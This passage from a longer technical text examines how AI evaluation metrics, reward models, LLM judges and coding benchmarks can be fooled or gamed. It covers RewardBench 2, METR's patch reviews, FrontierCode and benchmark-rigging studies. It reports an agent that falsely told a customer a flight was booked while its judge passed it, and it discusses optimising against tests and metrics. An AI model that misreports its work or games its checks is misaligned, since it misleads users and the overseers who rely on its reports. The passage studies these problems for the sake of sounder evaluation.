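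OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user trial looks good. The second change matters more for problems that nobody has thought to test, because expert testers' doubts could then block a release.

### Reward models, category by category

Before training, developers can look for some of these gaps by testing a reward model on separate kinds of error, as ACES does for translation metrics. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

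The sixth category, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another, such as red to green. ACES has no equivalent category.

The table shows the best score in each category among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, along with the scores of three individual models. The Skywork model is a trained reward model, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are general language models that the researchers prompted to act as judges.

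| Category | What is wrong with the bad answers | Best score | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | a factual error | 87.2 | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | a broken rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | an incorrect result | 89.8 | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | a bad response to a potentially harmful request | 96.9 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
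| Focus | an answer that misses the point | 98.4 | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | not one of the several correct answers | 90.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

Five different models lead the six categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best of the 21 models at mathematics and the worst at focus. The Skywork model has the highest average, leads two categories and is never more than about 12 points behind the leader. The pattern is therefore milder than on ACES, where the metric with the highest total in 2022 led no category.

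Leaving out a category can change the ranking. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 to test judges but excludes Ties, because those items don't suit its method of choosing one best answer. Excluding Ties from the 2025 results moves another Skywork model, based on Qwen3-8B, from sixth place to third.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 predicts how useful the model is. They had one language model write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and used each of 113 reward models to pick the best answer. The correlation between a reward model's average and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive category. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

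The average was a much poorer guide to results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Suitable reward models, with averages from 49.8 to 68.5, all improved it by roughly six points. But when a reward model came from a different family than the model in training, the results were much worse, even if its average was high. A developer can therefore use the average to choose a reward model for picking answers, but needs to test that reward model in the training set-up before using it for reinforcement learning.

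The original RewardBench may itself have suffered from Goodhart's law. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the top models' scores on it had come to correlate negatively with the results of using those models in training. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new version, but this is weak evidence because the new test is harder. Stronger evidence is that scores on the two versions agreed less for other developers' models than for those that Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. They think this may mean that developers had tuned their models to the first version.

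### What LLM judges overlook

LLM judges also detected known errors unevenly in RewardBench 2. The researchers planted some of these errors. For part of the factuality category, they told a language model to make subtle factual mistakes. For the focus category, they altered the prompt slightly so that the answer would miss the original question.

Claude Opus 4 failed to pick the correct answer in 10.5 per cent of safety cases but in 58.1 per cent of those about precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10.2 per cent of mathematics cases and 38.1 per cent of those about precise instructions. Both judges did worst on precise instructions, where a short program could do better because it can easily check, for example, whether an answer contains the letter *u*. Malik and colleagues used such programs to label the answers. Both models date from the first half of 2025, so these rates are a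 poor guide to current judges.

Judging an AI agent is harder, because the judge must decide whether the agent did what it claims to have done. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on simulated customer service for shops and airlines. A program checks the final state of the database, so researchers know whether each attempt succeeded, but the judge sees only the transcript. In one case, the booking system returned an error because the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. A judge with generic instructions passed the attempt.

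To reduce such mistakes, Quinn and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise the judge's instructions, using attempts whose outcomes they already knew. The final instructions list five checks, including whether the agent verified the order and whether it fulfilled the request. They then compared several judges on 62 new attempts, of which 52 had failed.

| Judge | Failures it passed (of 52) | Successes it passed (of 10) | Accuracy |
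|---|---|---|---|
| Generic instructions | 9 | 2 | 72.6% |
| Revised instructions | 6 | 2 | 77.4% |
| Generic instructions plus four examples | 17 | 3 | 61.3% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 83.9% |

Accuracy is a misleading summary here. The "judge" with the highest accuracy rejects every attempt, so it is useless for finding agents that work. The generic judge was 72.6 per cent accurate, yet nine of the 11 attempts it passed had failed. Quinn and colleagues argue that these false passes matter most, because a false pass can put a broken agent into use, while a false rejection usually means only another attempt.

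The revised instructions improve the judge less than the paper suggests. The paper says they roughly halved the rate of false passes, but the drop from nine to six is a third. That difference comes from three attempts and isn't statistically significant. On a second test, with simulated online shopping, the revised judge passed 22 of 47 failures and the generic one passed 23. Both the judge and the agent were the same small model, with 7 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might make far fewer mistakes.

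Like ACES, these tests measure coverage, because nobody trained the agents to score well with the judge. But if a developer used the generic judge as a reward in training, an agent that falsely announced a booking would sometimes get as high a reward as one that made the booking.

### Code that passes the tests but can't be merged

Coding benchmarks usually score a model by running tests on the code it writes. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, with tests based on those the original developers wrote. In practice, a project's maintainers also review code before merging it into the project.

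METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared these two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches (proposed changes to the code), and none was ready to merge. Every patch had at least three of the following five kinds of problem.

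| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| The agent didn't write adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

The first problem, which the tests are designed to catch, was much less common in patches that passed. The other problems were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed, although four patches are too few for reliable percentages. The staff estimated that the patches that passed would still take an average of 26 minutes to fix, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers took to do these tasks from scratch.

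In a later, larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so that a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50.

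Even after this correction, the models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when the tests did. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these were merely untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the code or didn't solve the problem. METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, because the agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to reviewers' comments as a human developer would.

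Both studies compare two ways of judging the same patches, not the same model before and after training, so neither shows that optimising for tests made the code worse. The 2026 results contain some evidence against harm. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. A model that gets better at programming may also write cleaner code, or the developers may have trained for code quality directly. METR did find that scores from maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. But the difference was much smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

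The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. More recent evidence comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in the results. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark of 150 tasks that open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects. It covers six requirements:

- The code solves the problem.
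- It doesn't break anything else.
- It passes the project's build and style checks.
- The agent's own tests detect the original fault.
- The patch changes no more than it needs to.
- The code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

Programs can check most of these. For example, they run the agent's tests on the original faulty code, where the tests should fail. An LLM judge scores readability and design, so this part of the benchmark could have the same kinds of blind spots as other LLM judges. To find weaknesses, the maintainers tried to get passing scores with deliberately bad solutions. A patch that breaks any essential requirement scores zero, and other patches receive a weighted score for what they get right.

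In one task, the agent has to replace every warning message in a program with a call to a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed where the new function sends its messages, part of each long warning would go to the wrong place.

When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8 per cent on the full set and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria, and compared six models on both versions.

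| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Even the best current models therefore lose more than half the available points when the score covers more than working code. We can't tell from these figures whether the gap that METR found has narrowed, because Cognition doesn't report how often the same patches would pass ordinary tests alone. The ranking also depends on the version. SWE-2 came third on the older version, less than five points behind the leader, but last on the new one. It may have been tuned to tasks like the old ones, or it may be worse at large changes.

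## Can several scores be combined into one safe score?

A developer who has separate scores for omissions, numbers and names still has to choose one system, which means combining the scores, even if only by eye. A formula makes the method explicit, but the result depends on weights that somebody chose.

### How the weights pick the winner

The ACES-Score gives five of its ten categories a weight of 5, four a weight of 1, and punctuation a weight of 0.1. These weights are the penalties for major, minor and punctuation errors in a common scheme for human annotation, but Moghe and colleagues had to decide which categories were major. They classed wrong-language text as minor because a language detector or a human editor can easily spot it, and real-world knowledge as minor because they didn't expect metrics to incorporate such knowledge. Neither reason concerns the harm to a reader, who may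 find a translation in the wrong language useless.

KG-BERTScore has the highest total of the 24 metrics from 2022, at 17.5. Moghe and colleagues don't publish an equally weighted ranking, but anyone can calculate one from their category scores. KG-BERTScore's ten category scores add up to 4.63, which puts it eleventh, behind BERTScore (4.82) and far behind the XL version of MetricX trained on direct assessments (6.45). Ranking each metric by its worst category changes the order again.

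| Metric | Rank by ACES-Score | Rank with equal weights | Rank by worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-BERTScore | 1 | 11 | 18 |
| MetricX XL (DA) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| CometKiwi | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| BERTScore | 15 | 8 | 6 |

The weights don't have to be equal for first place to change. If the largest weight were 4 instead of 5, MetricX XL would lead by 14.4 to 14.2. MetricX XL does well under all three rules, so its good record doesn't depend much on the weights, whereas KG-BERTScore's does.

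Moghe and colleagues acknowledge that their weights can produce artificial gains and losses. In 2023, the language-model judge GEMBA-MQM had a higher total than chrF (6.4 against 3.7), even though chrF scored above 0.6 in six categories and GEMBA-MQM did so in none. They recommend using the total mainly to notice quickly that a metric has changed, before looking at the categories.

### What each rule ignores

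An invented example shows how much the choice of rule for combining scores matters. Suppose a developer tests three translation systems on four kinds of difficulty and records the percentage of items each system gets right on each kind.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 84 | 86 | 76 |
| Numbers | 84 | 86 | 77 |
| Names | 70 | 84 | 76 |
| Negation | 94 | 56 | 79 |
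| Mean | 83 | 78 | 77 |
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Worst category | 70 | 56 | 76 |

System A has the highest mean, B has the best mean rank and C has the best worst category. If names counted three times as much as the other categories, B would also have the highest mean, by 80.0 to 78.7.

A mean lets a strong result make up for a weak one, so A's 94 on negation hides its 70 on names. Mean rank ignores the size of the differences. B comes last on negation with 56 per cent, but its mean rank would be the same if it had come last with 78. Ranking by the worst category stops a developer from neglecting any measured category, but it ignores improvements in the others. The ranking can also depend heavily on chance if the worst category has few items, as the song titles in ACES do.

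The developer could also set a minimum score for every category. If the minimum is 75 per cent, only C passes. If it is 60 per cent, both A and C pass, and the developer needs a second rule to choose between them. FrontierCode combines this kind of threshold with a weighted score. Thresholds suit errors that high scores elsewhere cannot excuse, such as a wrong dose.

The developer could also publish the four results with no total. A hospital could then reject B because of its results on negation, while a user who mostly translates lists of names might prefer it. Publishing the results separately keeps the most information, but readers in a hurry will probably add them up anyway. No rule, including this one, can account for a kind of error that nobody measured.

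### Arrow's theorem and unstable rankings

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to AI evaluation by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models, no method that uses only the ranking on each task can satisfy all of these conditions:

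- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- No single task always determines the overall order.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, not on which other models take part.

The last condition usually fails in practice. In an example adapted from Zhang and Hardt, four tasks rank three models in the order A, B, C, three tasks rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. If we count how often each model beats another, A and B have 10 wins each and C has 7. If we then add a model D that ranks below B on all nine tasks but above A on three of them, B gains nine wins and A gains only six. B now leads A by 19 to 16, although every task still ranks A and B in the same order.

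Comparing the models two at a time avoids this problem but leaves no overall winner, because A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a mean of actual scores. Adding a metric to the ACES results, for instance, leaves all the other totals unchanged. But scores from different metrics need a common scale before averaging, and scaling can again let a new entry affect how the others compare. In 2024, WMT's AutoRank rescaled each metric's results to the same range, from the best system to the worst. A new system with a terrible result on one metric would shrink the other systems' differences on that metric, and so reduce that metric's influence on the ranking.

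Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable mean scores can be. They simulated replacing some of the correct answers in a task with random ones, which brings all the models' scores closer together but keeps their order. This affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving that task a smaller weight. They then searched for the set of changes that altered the ranking most.

Among the benchmarks that average scores, the more the tasks disagreed about how to rank the models, the more the search could change the overall ranking (correlation 0.96). Disagreement is 0 when all the tasks rank the models identically. GLUE, a set of similar language tasks, scored 0.16, and the search reversed 11 per cent of its pairs of models. OpenLLM, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, scored 0.82, and the search reversed 54 per cent. These are worst cases, in which one task could count up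 to a hundred times as much as another. Even when no task could count more than twice as much as another, the search reversed 13 per cent of OpenLLM's pairs and moved one of its 100 models by about 45 places.

Part of this result is unavoidable, because if all the tasks rank the systems the same way, any weighted average of them will too. A stable ranking may therefore only mean that the tasks are redundant, which is a poor reason to drop the ones that rank the systems differently.

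Real tasks and metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings, though, so Arrow's first condition may be stricter than evaluation needs. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined when majority comparisons give a consistent order. They used results from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, treating metrics as voters and models as candidates, across 83 sets of models. The order was always consistent when the voters were three similar measures of accuracy, but only 81 per cent of the time when they were one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency (running time and length of output). Metrics are thus easiest to combine when they measure nearly the same thing, but combining them then adds the least information.

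For the other cases, Gordienko and colleagues suggest publishing a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. In a test on 80 other datasets, 40 had a consistent ranking and 21 more had a single overall winner. Of the remaining 19, 18 had a useful shortlist. A shortlist is less convenient for a developer than a single winner, but in these cases the choice of formula would decide the winner.

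### Optimising several metrics at once

A combined score needs to be more reliable as a target for optimisation than as a way to compare finished systems, because optimisation favours outputs that the score overrates. Averaging can remove some of this error. Suppose *n* metrics each measure quality with an error variance of 1, and the correlation between any two metrics' errors is ρ. The error variance of their average is

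ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

With five metrics and independent errors, this is 0.2. If ρ is 0.6, it is 0.68, and adding more metrics cannot bring it below 0.6. In the earlier regressional example, a translation that scored 4 on one such metric had an expected quality of 2. If it averaged 4 across five metrics with independent errors, its expected quality would be 3.3, but if ρ is 0.6, it would be 2.4.

Human ratings confirm that combining metrics can help. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Gemini 1.0 Pro translate each text 128 times and used metrics to choose one translation, either by MBR or by a reference-free score. For comparison, they used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, without a metric. Raters marked the errors in translations of 400 texts for each of six language pairs.

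Choosing by a single metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding, and in four cases it produced significantly worse translations. The best combination ranked the 128 versions by each of several metrics, including word-matching ones, and chose the version with the best average rank. It was significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and it was the best of all the methods in five of the six language pairs.

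The ratings for Chinese user reviews translated into English show what can be lost by relying on a single metric. The figures are average penalties for errors, so lower is better.

| How the translation was chosen | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no metric | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| MetricX alone | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| Average rank over several metrics | 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.06 |

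Selecting translations with MetricX made them more fluent but nearly doubled the penalty for wrong meaning. The combination kept part of the fluency gain with little loss of accuracy, although its total isn't significantly different from greedy decoding's on these reviews alone.

In another text, a seller says that an item has not been shipped yet. MetricX and xCOMET favoured a translation that says the item is out of stock, while CometKiwi and COMET scored it lower than the greedy version. Because the metrics disagreed, the combinations did not choose it. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found single metrics more helpful because translation models were less fluent then, so there was more to gain from picking the most fluent version.

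Disagreement between metrics can't help when they all make the same mistake. XCOMET-Ensemble, which combines models of one family, beat both the XL and XXL versions of xCOMET in eight ACES categories in 2023. Its total was 17.3, compared with 13.3 and 11.6. But on wrong-language text it got most pairs wrong and did slightly worse than the XL version alone. Kanojia and colleagues had the same problem when they combined MetricX and CometKiwi, until they added a language detector, a different kind of check that helped more there than another similar metric.

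The same arithmetic applies to averaging several reward models. Errors that differ between the models tend to cancel out, but errors they all learned from the same human comparisons remain. A more cautious rule takes the lowest score instead of the average, so an answer must score well on every reward model. This also fails if they all overrate the answer. Kovacs and colleagues expect similar problems in training on human preferences, because the preference data resemble the data used to train metrics.

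A rubric reward breaks a judgement into separate criteria and adds up the results. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but it doesn't guarantee that the criteria cover what matters. Sahoo and Shenk's legal reward had three parts, but none required an answer. A threshold that gave zero to any response without an answer would have removed the incentive to stop answering. Adding a criterion can also weaken the existing ones, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. The Hunyuan team's rubric-based judge covers far more kinds of error, but the gains were much smaller under a second judge.

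### Checking with a held-out metric

A held-out metric can show whether a gain is real only if it doesn't share the errors of the metric the developer optimised. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use "metric interference" to mean tuning and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones.

They first compared a large translation model with a smaller one, without using any metric to choose the outputs. In more than 70 per cent of cases, COMET and chrF agreed on whether a translation had improved. When they then used COMET to choose the smaller model's translations by MBR, agreement fell to about 63 per cent, and in roughly a third of cases COMET's score rose while chrF's fell. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET's score rose by almost two points on average. Choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET's scores, though by less, so COMET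 would have been a biased check on BLEURT.

Filtering training data seems to cause less trouble. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on texts that CometKiwi had rated highly, and it beat a model trained on randomly chosen texts on all nine metrics they used, including BLEU and chrF. They had no human ratings for this comparison, but agreement among such different metrics makes a real improvement more likely.

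The automatic scores from the Gemini experiment, averaged over all 14 language pairs in the test, show how the verdict can depend on which metric a developer holds out.

| How the translation was chosen | MetricX (lower is better) | xCOMET | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| CometKiwi | 1.57 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 51.9 |

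A developer who chose translations with MetricX and checked them with xCOMET would report a gain of 3.2 points, but Kovacs and colleagues found no general improvement in the human ratings. Checking with COMET instead would show a slight loss, and checking with chrF a large one. The fall in chrF isn't reliable evidence of harm either, because chrF penalises any rewording, good or bad.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a more careful procedure. The researchers used CometKiwi only to choose translations, evaluated the results with five other metrics and had people rate the English–Japanese translations. The human ratings are needed because the metrics disagree. In the last row of the table, the translations chosen by CometKiwi show a clear gain on xCOMET, almost none on MetricX and a loss on chrF.

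Pombal and colleagues also tested held-out metrics on Unbabel's COMET-tuned system from WMT24. They measured how well each metric's comparisons of this system with its strongest rivals matched the human rankings, on the contest's scale from 0 to 1. COMET scored 0.678, and the held-out metrics did no better, with 0.652 for MetricX, 0.648 for both xCOMET and CometKiwi, and 0.456 for chrF. A held-out metric has to be accurate as well as independent, and chrF was independent but not accurate.

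AutoRank, the average of several held-out metrics, also scored 0.648. Pombal and colleagues, several of whom work at Unbabel, propose a correction called MintAdjust. It uses translations made without metric selection to learn how COMET's scores relate to those of other metrics, then predicts what COMET would have given the tuned system. MintAdjust scored 0.685 against the strongest rivals, but over all the systems it scored 0.828, the same as COMET. So the correction helps a little where the systems are close, but most of the problem remains.

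### Can a published profile become a target?

Raising ten scores honestly is harder than raising one, but a developer may not need to raise all ten. Suppose the developer of a metric with chrF's 2022 scores could make it perfect in any category without changing the others. Perfect scores on overtranslation and undertranslation alone would lift its ACES-Score from 3.7 to 20.2, above KG-BERTScore's 17.5. A program created the errors in both categories by using WordNet to replace nouns, so one narrow skill might be enough. The same two perfect scores would also put the metric barely in first place if all categories had equal weight. To lead when metrics are ranked by their worst category, it would also need perfect scores on real-world knowledge and mistranslation, and mistranslation covers dozens of different phenomena.

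Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, made this kind of calculation for two sets of language-model tests. For each model, they found the fewest tasks its developer would have to train on to take first place, assuming that training on a task produces a perfect score there and changes nothing else. They compared four rules, including mean win rate, the share of models that a model equals or beats on a task, averaged over tasks. The table gives the result for the median model.

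| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean is easy to game because large gains on a few weak tasks can close the gap with the leader. A model that trails by an average of 5 points over 24 tasks needs 120 more points in total, which it could get by gaining 40 on each of three tasks. Catching up on mean win rate requires gains on more tasks, but with that rule, adding a new model can reverse the order of two others. The maintainers of HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, switched from win rates to mean scores for their 2025 leaderboard partly for that reason.

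Models already near the top are also a greater worry than typical ones, because their developers have the most to gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1 per cent of the models, or some 44, could take first place by mean score after training on five tasks or fewer. The share is half as large under mean win rate and a third as large under pairwise majority. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks is computationally hard in the worst case under mean win rate, but this offers little protection, because ordinary software solved the problem exactly for both real benchmarks.

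Private tasks would make this kind of gaming harder. If the organisers of a 24-task benchmark kept half the tasks secret, the median model on BIG-Bench Hard could not reach first place by mean score through training on the public half, because it needs at least 13 tasks. A strong model that needs only three might still succeed. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from producing thousands of similar items by the published method. Training on those items improves a metric if it learns from artificial omissions to detect real ones, but not if it learns only the pattern of the test items. To tell which has happened, evaluators need new items built in a different way and the labour to keep making them.

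Human ratings are the best check on all these methods, but they are expensive. Kovacs and colleagues' study required ratings of almost 30,000 translations. Each translation had only one rater because of budget limits, and four of the selection methods were tested on only two language pairs. A random sample can also miss rare errors. If an error occurs in one text in 500, a sample of 400 has a 45 per cent chance of missing it, and evaluators would need about 1,500 texts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

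Evaluators can get more from a small budget by also sending raters the translations on which dissimilar metrics disagree, such as the one-third of cases in which COMET's score rose and chrF's fell. These translations are more likely to reveal a new kind of error, but they can't show how common it is, so evaluators still need the random sample. If developers repeatedly use the same raters to choose between versions of a system, those ratings become a target too, as users' thumbs-up ratings did for GPT-4o.
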